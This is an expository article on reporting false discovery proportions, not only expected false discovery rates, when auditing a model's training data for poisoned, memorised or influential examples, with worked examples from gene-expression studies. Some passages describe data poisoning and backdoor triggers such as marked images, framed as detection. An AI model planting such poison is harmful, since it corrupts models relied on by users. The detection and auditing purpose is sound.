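# Reporting the false discovery proportion, not only the expected false discovery rate, in audits that flag training examples

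## What an audit's error rate promises about its list of training examples

A training-data audit searches the examples a machine-learning model learned from for those that fit some description, such as examples an attacker planted, texts the model has memorised, or the examples behind one particular harmful output. The resulting list sometimes has hundreds of entries, and some of them will usually be wrong. Statisticians faced the same problem decades earlier in clinical trials and genetics, and they most often measure the error with the false discovery rate. This rate is the proportion of wrong entries averaged over many imagined repetitions of the audit, so the proportion in the one list an auditor actually has may be higher or lower.

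Suppose a company's chatbot has given a user instructions for something dangerous. An auditor checks the 10,000 examples that the company used for fine-tuning (a later, smaller round of training that shapes how a model behaves), lists 100 of them as causes of the answer, and reports a false discovery rate (FDR) of 10%. That rate can be correct even if none of the 100 contributed to the answer, though many readers will conclude that only about ten were listed wrongly.

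### The list and its errors

Each of the 10,000 examples is a candidate. The audit makes the same claim about every example it lists, here that the example caused the answer. A candidate for which the claim is untrue is a null example, whether or not it ends up on the list. A listed candidate is a flag, and a flag on a null example is a false flag. Write R for the number of flags and V for the number of false ones. The false discovery proportion of the list is then

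FDP = V / R, or 0 if the list is empty.

If 30 of the auditor's 100 flags are false, the FDP is 0.3. For a non-empty list it equals one minus what machine-learning researchers call precision, as Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, point out. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this proportion,

FDR = E[FDP],

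where the expectation runs over repetitions of the whole audit, with fresh data and a fresh list each time.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the FDR. Before then, the usual practice was to limit the familywise error rate, the probability of making even one false rejection. With thousands of tests, that limit is so strict that most real effects go undetected. Benjamini and Hochberg argued that someone who screens many candidates can accept a few false leads if they make up a small share of the list. They also wrote that controlling the FDP itself in every experiment would be "most desirable", but they explained that this is impossible because, if every candidate is null, any list with at least one entry has an FDP of 1.

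There is a way round this, which is to allow a small probability of failure. An exceedance guarantee fixes a limit g and a probability a in advance and promises

P(FDP > g) ≤ a.

With g = 0.2 and a = 0.05, for instance, at most one audit in twenty produces a list that is more than a fifth false. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, gave procedures that achieve this from the results of the individual tests. They report that N. Victor suggested the idea in a 1982 article, and that two statisticians who took up Victor's work in 1988 could not find a suitable procedure. Later papers call this controlling the false discovery exceedance, or FDX. Setting g to zero gives the familywise error rate, as *Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (2025) notes.

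A simultaneous bound goes further and attaches an upper limit B(L) to every list L in some family of lists:

P(FDP(L) ≤ B(L) for every L in the family) ≥ 1 − a.

Because all the limits hold simultaneously, the auditor may look at the results, choose a list, and then report the limit for that list. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous High-Probability Bounds on the False Discovery Proportion*, explain why this is useful. Analysts drop entries that look implausible, add ones that narrowly missed the cut-off, or rerun the procedure at another level and keep the list they prefer, and any of these choices voids an ordinary FDR or exceedance guarantee. Genovese and Wasserman (2004) presented an early version of the idea in *A Stochastic Process Approach to False Discovery Control*. They treated the FDP as a curve over all possible cut-offs and drew an envelope that lies above the whole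 curve with a stated confidence.

### What the audit claims about an example

These quantities are undefined until the auditor says what makes a flag false. Audits of training data make at least four different claims, each with its own null examples.

| Claim about the flagged example | The example is null if |
|---|---|
| Someone planted it as poison | nobody planted it, whatever effect it has |
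| It was in the training set | the training set holds no copy of it, at a stated degree of closeness |
| The model has memorised it | the model reproduces it no more readily than comparable text it never saw |
| It drives the harmful output (it is a driver) | its presence does not raise the chance of that output by more than a stated amount |

One flag in the chatbot audit marks a question and answer that an attacker slipped into the fine-tuning data along with fifty near copies. The flag is correct if it means that the example was planted, but it may well be wrong if it means that the example drove the output, because the fifty copies would still have the same effect if this one were deleted. Conversely, an honest chemistry question from a volunteer could drive the output even though nobody planted it.

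Experiments have found the same kind of split between the other claims. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages (a token is a word or a piece of one) that the models completed exactly when given the first half. After every exact copy of those passages was deleted from the training data, retrained models still completed about 40% of them. When partial matches were also removed, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the passages the retrained models still completed had near duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others were patterns that a model can continue, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication on OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, in which many of the completed passages were software licences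 and similar boilerplate.

Suppose an auditor flags a licence header as "in the training set" because the model completes it. The flag may be wrong if only exact copies count and right if near copies count too, so the same list can have a different false discovery proportion (FDP) under each definition. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) fixes the definition beforehand. It sets a length, a measure of distance between texts, and a tolerance, and counts a candidate as a member of the training set if the set contains any text within that tolerance.

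A list can also be correct about membership in the training data but wrong, for every entry, about whether the model can be made to reproduce the text. In the experiments of *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a test based only on how well a model predicts a text could in some cases recognise training texts with a score of 0.97, while the rate of extraction from the same models was zero. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known membership tests and found no correlation between the test's success and extraction.

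Even a memorised text may not be extractable. Cooper and colleagues call a text memorised, loosely, when the model gives it an unusually high probability, and extractable when a prompt reliably brings it out. When they tested Llama 3.1 70B on passages from books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was in one case enough to support a claim of memorisation, though no feasible number of attempts would make the model print a passage that improbable.

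The claim about drivers is the hardest to make precise. Researchers usually define the influence of a training example as a leave-one-out effect, meaning the change in the model's behaviour when it is retrained without that example. Influence functions estimate this change without the retraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that carry a given fact, kept the facts that only the full model had learned, and looked at the ten sentences that one such method ranked as most influential for each fact. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 19% of those sentences named both halves of the fact (Paris and France, say) and 66% named only one.

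A sentence about Paris that never mentions France is a false flag if the claim is that it states the fact, but it may be a correct flag if the claim is that it pushed the model towards the answer. Examples that state a fact are not necessarily the ones that most affect the prediction, as *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) also reports. An auditor who checks the flags by reading the sentences is therefore checking the first claim, even when the audit report makes the second.

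Leave-one-out also has problems, according to Sindlinger and colleagues. The effect it measures varies with the randomness of retraining, and it can miss the joint effect of a group of examples, such as the attacker's fifty copies. To make a usable claim about drivers, auditors therefore have to state the size of the effect, whether they remove the example alone or with its near copies, and how many retraining runs they average over.

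### From scores to p-values

An audit method gives each candidate a score, and a high score is a reason to flag. How high is high enough depends on what null examples score by luck. A p-value puts the score on a common scale. Its defining property, in Lehmann and Romano's account, is that for a null example

P(p ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1,

so a null example gets a p-value of 0.01 or less at most one time in a hundred.

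A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the candidate's if the candidate is null. People often misread it as the probability that the candidate is null. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are null, 100 are real drivers, and the auditor flags every example with a p-value of 0.01 or less. About 99 null examples will be flagged by chance. Even if all 100 drivers are flagged too, which is optimistic, about half of the list will be null, although each test has a false positive rate of 1%.

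Where no theory describes how null examples score, the auditor can measure it. A calibration set is a collection of examples known to be null. With n of them, the conformal p-value of a candidate is

p = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration examples match or beat the candidate, p is 5/1000, or 0.005. The formula works because, if the candidate is null and the auditor drew it in the same way as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance that it lands in the top 1% is at most 1%. This argument doesn't depend on the scoring method, which makes conformal p-values attractive for large neural networks, whose scores nobody can describe with a formula.

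The audit's guarantee depends on the calibration set, which also determines what claim the p-value tests. To test for memorisation, Cooper and colleagues use texts from outside the training set that match the candidates in source, format and length, such as Wikipedia entries from after the model's training cutoff. The chatbot audit needs a different set because all 10,000 of its candidates are training examples. Its auditor needs examples known to have had no effect on the answer, which are much harder to find.

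Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) caution in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn, so an auditor with one unlucky set can get p-values that are too small for many candidates. Sharing one set also makes the p-values depend on each other, but Bates and colleagues proved that the standard rule for controlling the FDR still works under this particular dependence.

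### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule on ten candidates

That standard rule is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, or BH. The auditor picks a level q for the FDR, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the i-th smallest with i × q / m. The auditor then finds the largest i for which the p-value is no greater than this threshold, and flags the candidates with the i smallest p-values.

Here is the rule at q = 0.1 on ten candidates, so that the thresholds rise in steps of 0.01.

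| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | no |

The auditor flags the first five. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, when the p-values are independent, the FDR of this rule is at most q times the share of candidates that are null. With q = 10% and six null candidates out of ten, the false discovery proportion is therefore at most 6% on average.

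The list has an FDP of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and the BH calculation does not show which. An FDP of 1 is hard to believe here, because if all ten candidates were null and their scores were independent, five or more p-values at or below 0.05 would occur in about six of every 100,000 audits. But this argument relies on independence and on the particular p-values, and the printed "10%" gives no information about either. The argument also fails if the scores have a shared factor, a common source of error that makes many of them wrong together.

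BH also requires a large enough calibration set. To flag 100 of 10,000 candidates at q = 0.1, the auditor needs the hundredth smallest p-value to be 0.001 or less, and a conformal p-value can be that small only with at least 999 calibration examples. With 99 examples, no p-value falls below 0.01, so the auditor must flag at least 1,000 candidates or none.

### How much an average leaves open

Two audit methods that each flag 100 examples per audit can both have an FDR of 10% but distribute their errors differently. Method A makes exactly ten false flags in every audit. Method B makes none in nine audits out of ten, and in the tenth all 100 of its flags are false.

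The two methods have very different consequences for a company that deletes the flagged examples and retrains. With method A, it loses ten harmless examples each time, which hardly matters, and removes ninety causes of the problem. With method B, it usually does better, but one time in ten it deletes 100 harmless examples, leaves every cause in place and believes the problem is solved. An auditor who has run a method once can't tell from its FDR whether it behaves more like A or B. Song and colleagues make the same complaint about FDR control in general, which they say provides "no guarantee for the dataset at hand".

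BH itself behaves much like Method B when all the candidates are null. Every flag is then false, so the FDP is 0 if the list is empty and 1 otherwise. An auditor who uses BH at 10% on independent p-values to search clean data for poisoned examples will get an empty list about nine times in ten and a list of only false flags the rest of the time.

Empty lists also lower the average FDP, because they count as an FDP of zero. Benjamini and Hochberg wrote the FDR as the probability that a list is not empty, multiplied by the average FDP of non-empty lists. If half of all audits come back empty, an FDR of 10% is compatible with an average FDP of 20% among the audits that find something, which are the ones people read about.

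The FDR does put some limit on how bad a single list can be, and the derivation takes a few lines. Choose any level g. In every audit where the FDP is at least g, count it as exactly g, and in every other audit count it as zero. This never overstates the FDP, so the average of the new numbers, which is g × P(FDP ≥ g), can't be larger than the FDR. Dividing by g gives

P(FDP ≥ g) ≤ FDR / g,

which is Markov's inequality applied to the FDP. For an FDR of 10% and g = 0.5 the limit is 0.2. An audit that truthfully prints "FDR 10%" may thus have a one-in-five chance that half its list or more is false. Without further assumptions nobody can improve on this, because a method that is half wrong in one audit out of five and flawless in the other four has an FDR of exactly 10%.

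Lehmann and Romano, who give this inequality, call it very crude. To use it to ensure that no more than one audit in twenty produces a list with at least 20% false flags, the auditor would have to run the FDR procedure at 1% and would probably lose many true flags. An FDP guarantee can be converted into an FDR guarantee with little loss. A method that keeps the FDP at or below 10% in at least 95% of audits has an FDR of at most 14.5%, since the average FDP can't exceed 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9. How close real audits come to the worst case depends largely on how strongly the errors in their scores are correlated.

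### Reporting a proportion that nobody has observed

The auditor doesn't know the FDP of the list. Benjamini and Hochberg stressed that the proportion remains unknown even after the experiment and analysis, because nobody knows which flags are false. Genovese and Wasserman said the same of their curve, but added that one can still draw inferences about it. In practice, "reporting the FDP" therefore means reporting an estimate of it, an upper bound on it, or the result of checking some of the flags.

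An estimate of the FDP and a bound on it can be far apart, as the ten candidates show. With a cut-off of 0.041, ten null examples would produce 10 × 0.041 = 0.41 false flags on average. Dividing by the five flags gives an estimated FDP of about 8%.

For an upper bound, the auditor can start from Holm's procedure, which limits the probability of even one false flag and needs no assumption about how the p-values depend on each other. It compares the smallest p-value with a/10, the next with a/9, then a/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. At a = 0.1 the first three candidates pass and the fourth fails, since 0.03 is more than 0.1/7. Those three flags are therefore all true with at least 90% confidence. Even if the other two flags are both false, the FDP is then at most 40%. Genovese and Wasserman proposed this way of extending a list from a rule like Holm's in 2006, and *Smoothed Nested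 Testing on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2019) gives a short proof. A formula from Katsevich and Ramdas, which requires independent null p-values, also gives a bound of two false flags at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, its bound is three and the Holm-based bound is four.

The same five flags have an estimated FDP of 8% and an upper bound of 40%. Both figures are correct, but the estimate describes the average at that cut-off, and a reader can apply only the bound to this particular list, at a stated risk of being wrong.

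Checking flags by hand avoids p-values, but it works only for claims that can be checked. If the claim is that a text was in the training set, an auditor who has the set can look up every flagged text and count the false flags. Checking whether an example drove the model's behavior means retraining the model without it, probably several times. Checking whether an example was planted as poison may require a confession or a server log.

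For these ten candidates, an auditor could report, "With 90% confidence, at most two of the five examples we flag are false flags." The chatbot's auditor has only the FDR and must make a weaker claim: "We chose these 100 examples by a method whose lists are on average at most 10% false. The chance that such a list is at least half false is at most one in five."

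## Gene-expression studies: how far one list can stray from its expected error rate

In gene-expression studies, many errors occur together, and researchers can measure how far this moves the false discovery proportion (FDP) of a single list from its expected value. Such a study measures the activity of thousands of genes in two groups of tissue samples, for instance from patients and healthy people, and tests whether each gene's activity differs between the groups. Each gene is a candidate, like a training example in an audit, and is null if its activity does not truly differ.

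Researchers can also create data in which every gene is null. They take samples of one kind of tissue and split them into two groups at random, so any difference between the groups is due to chance and every gene on the resulting list is a false discovery. Each split takes little computation, so they can repeat this thousands of times. An auditor who wanted to do the same with a language model might have to retrain the model for every repetition.

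### Random splits of real samples

Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, used 119 human liver samples from GTEx, a public collection of tissue data. They drew two groups of five samples 10,000 times, and each time computed a z-score for each of 10,000 genes. A z-score is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. For a null gene, one with no true difference between the groups, it should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaged over all the draws, the z-scores matched this distribution almost perfectly, but in single draws they often did not. Some draws had far too many moderately large z-scores, and others had too few.

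To find the cause, Sun and Stephens drew a separate pair of random groups for every gene, which breaks the links between genes but leaves each gene's own test unchanged. The distortion disappeared, so the individual tests were sound and correlation between genes had caused it. Genes can be correlated through a shared factor such as inflammation. If the five livers in one group happen to be more inflamed, hundreds of genes that respond to inflammation will differ between the groups at once.

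In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the group labels in several kinds of real biological data and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH). For data on DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA), more than 95% of the resulting lists were empty at a level of 5%, consistent with BH's guarantee. But the remaining lists sometimes contained thousands of sites, up to a fifth of all those tested. In a smaller data set of about 65 metabolites, a list could contain 85% of them.

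Independent tests would also give a non-empty list about one time in twenty, but about nine in ten of those lists would have a single entry. A reader would be suspicious of a single entry, but Kanduri and colleagues warn that analysts who see thousands tend to reason that so many findings can't all be false. All the findings in their shuffled data were false. BH is nonetheless the default in DESeq2, edgeR and limma, three standard programs for gene-expression data.

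### Bursts of false discoveries

Most real studies have some true effects to find, so their lists are rarely all false. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, simulated this more ordinary case. They started from measurements of 22,283 genes in 37 people, 23 of whom had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and fitted a model with three shared factors. In this model the z-score of gene i is

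z = true effect + (weights of gene i) × (three shared factors) + (noise of gene i alone).

The factors take new random values in each simulated study but are the same for all genes within it. Kluger and Owen gave each gene a 10% chance of a true effect that raised its z-score by 2 on average, and ran BH at 10% on 25,000 simulated studies. The FDP averaged less than 10%, but its distribution had a long right tail. Some lists had an FDP far above the average, a behaviour Kluger and Owen call bursty.

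They then measured how much of the variation in the FDP came from the shared factors by drawing 1,000 sets of factor values and simulating 1,000 studies with each set. The variance of the FDP between sets was about 325 times the average variance within a set, so the three factors accounted for more than 99% of the variation. An analyst who repeated a study with fresh noise for each gene but the same factor values would get almost the same FDP every time, so agreement between the repetitions would not show that the FDP is low.

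Bursts need strong correlations across the whole set of tests, and they are worst when there are few true effects. A factor that pushes many null genes past the cut-off raises the FDP less when the list also contains many true discoveries. Kluger and Owen proved an extreme case of this. If the number of true effects grows more slowly than the square root of the number of tests, and the factors take values at which BH keeps listing genes, then the FDP tends to 1 while the list contains a fixed share of all the genes tested. For 10,000 candidates the square root is 100, the number of real drivers in one of the chatbot examples above, but the theorem is about limits and gives no sharp boundary for a particular audit.

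Strong correlation does little harm if it is only local and there are many tests. Kluger and Owen also divided the 22,283 tests into blocks of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 within each block and none between blocks, and the FDP was typically close to its target. Tests in the same block can produce false discoveries together, but with more than 200 blocks these errors average out, and the variance of the FDP is inversely proportional to the number of tests. A few hundred tests would make only a few such blocks, too few for the errors to average out.

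### A formula for the proportion in one list

Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, gives an exact formula for the FDP of a single BH list. Suppose that BH at level q lists R of m candidates. Its cut-off is then

τ = q × R / m.

Exactly R p-values are at or below τ, because BH would have produced a longer list if there were more. Rearranging τ = q × R / m gives R = m × τ / q.

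Now count the false discoveries. Let π₀ be the share of candidates that are null, so that there are m × π₀ null candidates, and let G₀(τ) be the share of these whose p-values are at or below τ. The number of false discoveries is V = m × π₀ × G₀(τ). Dividing V by R, the m cancels and

FDP = q × π₀ × G₀(τ) / τ.

The last factor, G₀(τ)/τ, is the inflation of the null tail. Null p-values fall at or below τ with probability τ, so its expected value is about 1. An inflation of 3 means three times as many null candidates passed the cut-off as expected. The formula holds for any dependence between the tests.

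In the BH example above, BH listed five of the ten candidates at q = 0.1, so τ is 0.05. If six of the ten are null and two of those six are on the list, G₀(τ) is 2/6 and the inflation is about 6.7. The formula then gives a false discovery proportion of 0.1 × 0.6 × 6.7 = 0.4, which matches two false discoveries out of five. With only six null candidates, an inflation this large can easily be luck. With thousands, luck averages out and the inflation stays close to 1 if the candidates are independent, but a shared factor that moves many of them together can push it away from 1.

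The formula also explains why correlation has so little effect on the average. At a cut-off fixed in advance, the inflation averages exactly 1 however strongly the tests are correlated. Correlation can change the false discovery rate (FDR) only because BH chooses its cut-off after seeing the data, which usually provides some correction. If the null z-scores in one data set are too spread out, more candidates have small p-values, so BH loosens its cut-off, and this reduces the inflation.

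A single list gets no such protection. Let W be the amount by which the average squared z-score of the null candidates exceeds 1 in one data set. For two-sided tests, which look for differences in either direction, Sun shows that weak correlation gives approximately

inflation ≈ 1 + k × W / 2,

where k is between about 6 and 10 at typical cut-offs. W is zero on average, and its standard deviation is about √2 × r, where r is the root-mean-square correlation between null candidates. The standard deviation of the inflation is therefore about k × r / √2. With r = 0.1 and k = 8, this comes to 0.57. The average FDP moves only in proportion to r², which in this case means a change of around 1%.

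Sun checked the prediction by simulating data sets with 10,000 candidates, 90% of them null, and applying BH at q = 10%. The nominal FDP, q × π₀, is then 0.09. Each row of the table summarises 4,000 simulated data sets.

| Root-mean-square correlation | Average FDP ÷ nominal value | Standard deviation of FDP ÷ nominal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
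| 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

A correlation of 0.1 between scores raises the standard deviation of the FDP from about 0.01 to about 0.05, even though one score then accounts for only 1% of the variation in another. Sun's approximation applies when the list contains a substantial share of all candidates. It does not cover very short lists, where the few most extreme scores determine the FDP.

Real gene data are more strongly correlated than the data in any row of the table. Sun made 1,000 data sets from random splits of the GTEx liver samples, in which the root-mean-square correlation was about 0.28, and added known artificial effects to 10% of the genes. BH at 10% had an average FDP of 0.080, slightly below the nominal 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.128. The FDP averaged 0.271 in the worst fifth of the lists and less than 0.07 in each of the other four fifths. Reporting 10% for every list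 would have overstated the FDP for most of them and greatly understated it for about one in five.

### Estimating the proportion among 1,579 leukaemia genes

After running BH, an analyst knows q and τ but not the null share or the inflation. Sun estimates both with cashr, a program from the earlier work with Stephens. Correlated noise can produce too many moderately large z-scores, but unlike strong true effects, it rarely produces very large ones. The program therefore models the observed z-scores as a mixture of true effects and noise whose distribution may depart from the bell curve in the ways that correlation allows. Fitting this model gives estimates of the null share and the noise distribution, and the noise distribution gives an estimate of G₀(τ).

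Sun compared these estimates with the known FDP in the 1,000 liver data sets.

| Lists, sorted by FDP | Average FDP | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Second fifth | 0.019 | 0.042 |
| Middle fifth | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| Highest fifth | 0.271 | 0.335 |

The estimates followed the true values closely, with a correlation of 0.96 and a typical error of 0.05, but on average they were too high in every fifth. Sun attributes this to a cautious default in cashr, which treats candidates as null and ambiguous scores as noise unless there is evidence otherwise. The test also favoured cashr, because Sun assigned the effects to random genes and drew them from a bell curve, a shape that suits the program.

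The leukaemia example uses a well-known data set of 7,128 genes, measured in 47 samples of one type of acute leukaemia and 25 of another. BH at 10% lists 1,579 genes, so τ is 0.1 × 1,579 / 7,128, or about 0.022. The program estimates that 81% of the genes are null, which is about 5,770 genes. Without inflation, about 128 of them would pass the cut-off. But the estimated inflation is 6.6, which raises the number to about 845, or more than half of the list. In terms of the formula,

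FDP ≈ 0.1 × 0.81 × 6.6 ≈ 0.54,

where the last figure comes from Sun's unrounded values. Someone who took the 10% at face value would expect about 158 false discoveries.

Nobody knows which of the 1,579 genes are truly different, so the estimate of 0.54 cannot be checked. It also has no margin of error, and Sun lists intervals for it among the open problems. Still, the errors in the liver data were small compared with the gap between 0.54 and 0.10. Even if the estimate were twice the true proportion, more than a quarter of the list would be false.

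Sun and Stephens give a more extreme example from mouse hearts, with 17,191 genes and only four pooled samples. BH at 10% listed 4,130 genes and cashr listed none. The data had many moderately large z-scores but no surplus of very large ones, a pattern typical of correlated noise. cashr estimated that up to 12% of the genes may differ slightly, but that every gene was at least 80% likely to be null. If that is right, at least four fifths of the BH list would be false on average. All these estimates assume that each gene's test is sound by itself. If the laboratory processed the two groups of samples differently, for example, cashr's estimates could also be wrong.

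### When the average itself exceeds its limit

In these simulations the average FDP was at the intended level. Until 2026 many statisticians believed that this always holds for two-sided tests with normally distributed errors, however the errors are correlated. Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof covers independent tests, and later proofs cover certain kinds of positive dependence, but none of these proofs covers correlated two-sided tests.

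*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) disproved the conjecture with an example in which BH at a level of 1% has an FDR above 1.04%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the example and the proof in about 90 minutes, after Dobriban gave it the definition of BH and asked it to prove or disprove the claim. In the example, 96% of the candidates are null, and one shared factor affects all the z-scores. When the factor is large, it pushes the null z-scores away from zero and pulls those of the true effects towards zero, so false discoveries increase as true ones disappear.

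The excess over 1% is tiny, but it comes from a small number of very bad lists. Sun simulated the example with 20,000 candidates and found that BH's expected error rate is below its nominal value for 94% of the factor's values. The other 6% cause the entire excess. When the factor takes a rare value around four standard deviations, about half of the list is false on average.

Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that the guarantee fails at every level. In the worst case, the true FDR is at least 1.36% for a nominal 1%, at least 6.3% for 5% and at least 12.1% for 10%. The worst-case ratio of true to nominal FDR grows without limit as the nominal level approaches zero, though very slowly. These examples are constructed, and Sun notes that it is unknown whether such cases occur in real data.

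There is also a limit on how badly BH can fail. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved that for two-sided tests whose null z-scores are jointly normal, with any correlation,

P(FDP ≥ x) ≤ e × π₀ × q / x,

where e is about 2.72. This is an exceedance guarantee for BH itself. It is weak at the usual levels: with q = 10% it allows up to a 54% chance that at least half of the list is false. (The one-in-five limit derived earlier from Markov's inequality assumes that the FDR really is at most 10%.) To bring that chance down to one in twenty, an analyst would have to run BH at about 0.9%. Wei's result also implies that the FDR at a nominal 1% can never exceed about 12.5%, however many tests there are, so the true worst case lies somewhere between that and Lei's 1.36%.

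For someone reading one list, the spread around the average matters more than these failures of the average itself. A rise in the average from 10% to 12% would hardly change anyone's decision. In the liver data, the average was fine, but one list in five was still about 27% false.

### When a false discovery rate is enough

An FDR suits people who act on many lists and lose little from each error. Suppose a company audits a different dataset every week, and a reader checks each flagged example before anyone deletes it. The reader wastes a few hours on a bad list, but over a year the average FDP will be close to the FDR. The same applies to a laboratory that screens thousands of genes and retests every one it lists.

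Kanduri and colleagues compared BH with several alternatives and found that methods which limit the chance of even one false discovery avoided the floods of false discoveries but missed the most true effects. As a compromise, they suggest the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the FDR below its chosen level under any dependence by dividing that level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 10,000 tests the divisor is about 9.8, so a nominal 10% becomes roughly 1%. In their simulations, the procedure made floods rarer and smaller but did not eliminate them. They still consider BH usable with correlated data, as long as readers understand that a long list may be entirely false.

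When there are many weakly dependent tests, the FDR also gives some indication of the FDP in a single list. In the first row of Sun's table, where the tests are independent, the FDP is usually between 0.07 and 0.11. Kluger and Owen's results extend this to tests with strong but local correlation. The FDR itself is also safer to rely on in such cases. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) gives a limit on the FDR that does not grow with the number of tests if correlations fade quickly enough with distance.

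Sun and Stephens argue that a method should also keep the FDP close to the nominal level in each data set, because researchers draw conclusions from the data set they have. This seems right for anyone who will act on one list and can't easily undo the result, such as the company that deletes 100 training examples and retrains its chatbot.

Even over a long series, the average FDP can differ from the share of all flags that are false. Suppose nine audits each flag 20 examples, of which one is false, and a tenth flags 200, of which 110 are false. The average FDP is 10%, since nine lists are 5% false and one is 55% false. But 119 of the 380 flags are false, or 31%. Bursts of false flags produce this gap because they make a list longer and raise its FDP. The FDP also averages out over a series only if the shared factors change from one audit to the next. Twelve monthly audits of the same model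 may all contain the same error.

### What training examples might have in common

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly the scores of training examples are correlated within an audit, so the following is inference from how auditors compute the scores.

The model itself is the most obvious candidate for a shared factor. An auditor usually has one trained model, and any accident of that training run can affect every score. Another candidate is the harmful output under investigation. Many influence methods compare each example's gradient, the direction in which the example would push the model's parameters, with the gradient of that output, so the output's gradient enters all 10,000 scores. If it mostly reflects that the output was a numbered list of chemical steps, every example with such a list may score highly, whether or not it had any effect.

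Near-duplicates create more local correlation. Sun and Stephens point out that if z-scores come in identical pairs and the pairs are independent, a large data set looks almost as it would without any correlation. Larger groups matter more. If 10,000 candidates came in groups of fifty exact copies, there would be only 200 different scores, and the FDP would vary as much as in an audit of 200 candidates. A single group can also greatly raise the FDP of a short list, since fifty harmless copies that score highly together would make up half of a list of 100.

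Audits that look for drivers may be especially prone to bursts, because they probably have few true effects among many candidates. A calibration set could help if the auditor scores it with the same model and output. An error that raises all scores equally will then raise the calibration scores too, and the conformal p-values will not change. But an error that affects only the chemistry examples will remain unless the calibration set contains a similar share of them.

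Auditors could test for bursts much as biologists do. Kanduri and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on data with no true effect, such as data with shuffled labels, and recording how long the lists get. To test a method that flags texts as members of the training set, an auditor could run the whole audit on texts that were certainly not in it. Repeating this with new texts but the same model would reveal only part of the variation, because any error that comes from the model would stay fixed, like the factor values that Kluger and Owen held constant. To see the rest, the auditor would need several separately trained models.

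An auditor with evidence as good as that for the leukaemia genes could truthfully report: "We flagged 1,579 candidates at a nominal false discovery rate of 10%, but their scores share errors, and we estimate that about half of the flags are false. This estimate tended to be too high in simulations, but it is not an upper limit."

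## Poisoned image and text datasets: finding the responsible examples by retraining on random subsets

An auditor with enough compute to retrain a model many times can run a randomised experiment on its training data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, trained hundreds or thousands of models on random subsets of a dataset, recorded which examples went into each, and used the results to list the examples responsible for a single prediction. This was an early attempt to provide a guarantee in the style of the false discovery rate (FDR) for such a list. The guarantee is for an average, but the same experiment also yields an upper bound on the false discovery proportion (FDP) of the auditor's particular list.

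### Measuring the effect of one example

In most of the experiments, an attacker adds a visible mark, such as a small red square, to a few training images. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen label to other images with that mark. The auditor starts from one of these wrong predictions and looks for the training images that caused it.

Deleting one image at a time doesn't work well here because losing a single image makes almost no difference, as with the fifty near copies in the chatbot example. Lin and colleagues planted 50 marked images in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, and found that the model still made the wrong prediction after they removed a random half of all the training data. Individual images matter only in smaller subsets, here those with about 10% to 50% of the data.

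Lin and colleagues therefore average the effect of an example over subsets of different sizes. Let U(S) be the score that a model trained on the subset S gives to the wrong label. Draw an inclusion probability p at random from a short list, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and build S by including every other example with probability p. The average marginal effect (AME) of example n is then

AME(n) = E[U(S with n) − U(S without n)].

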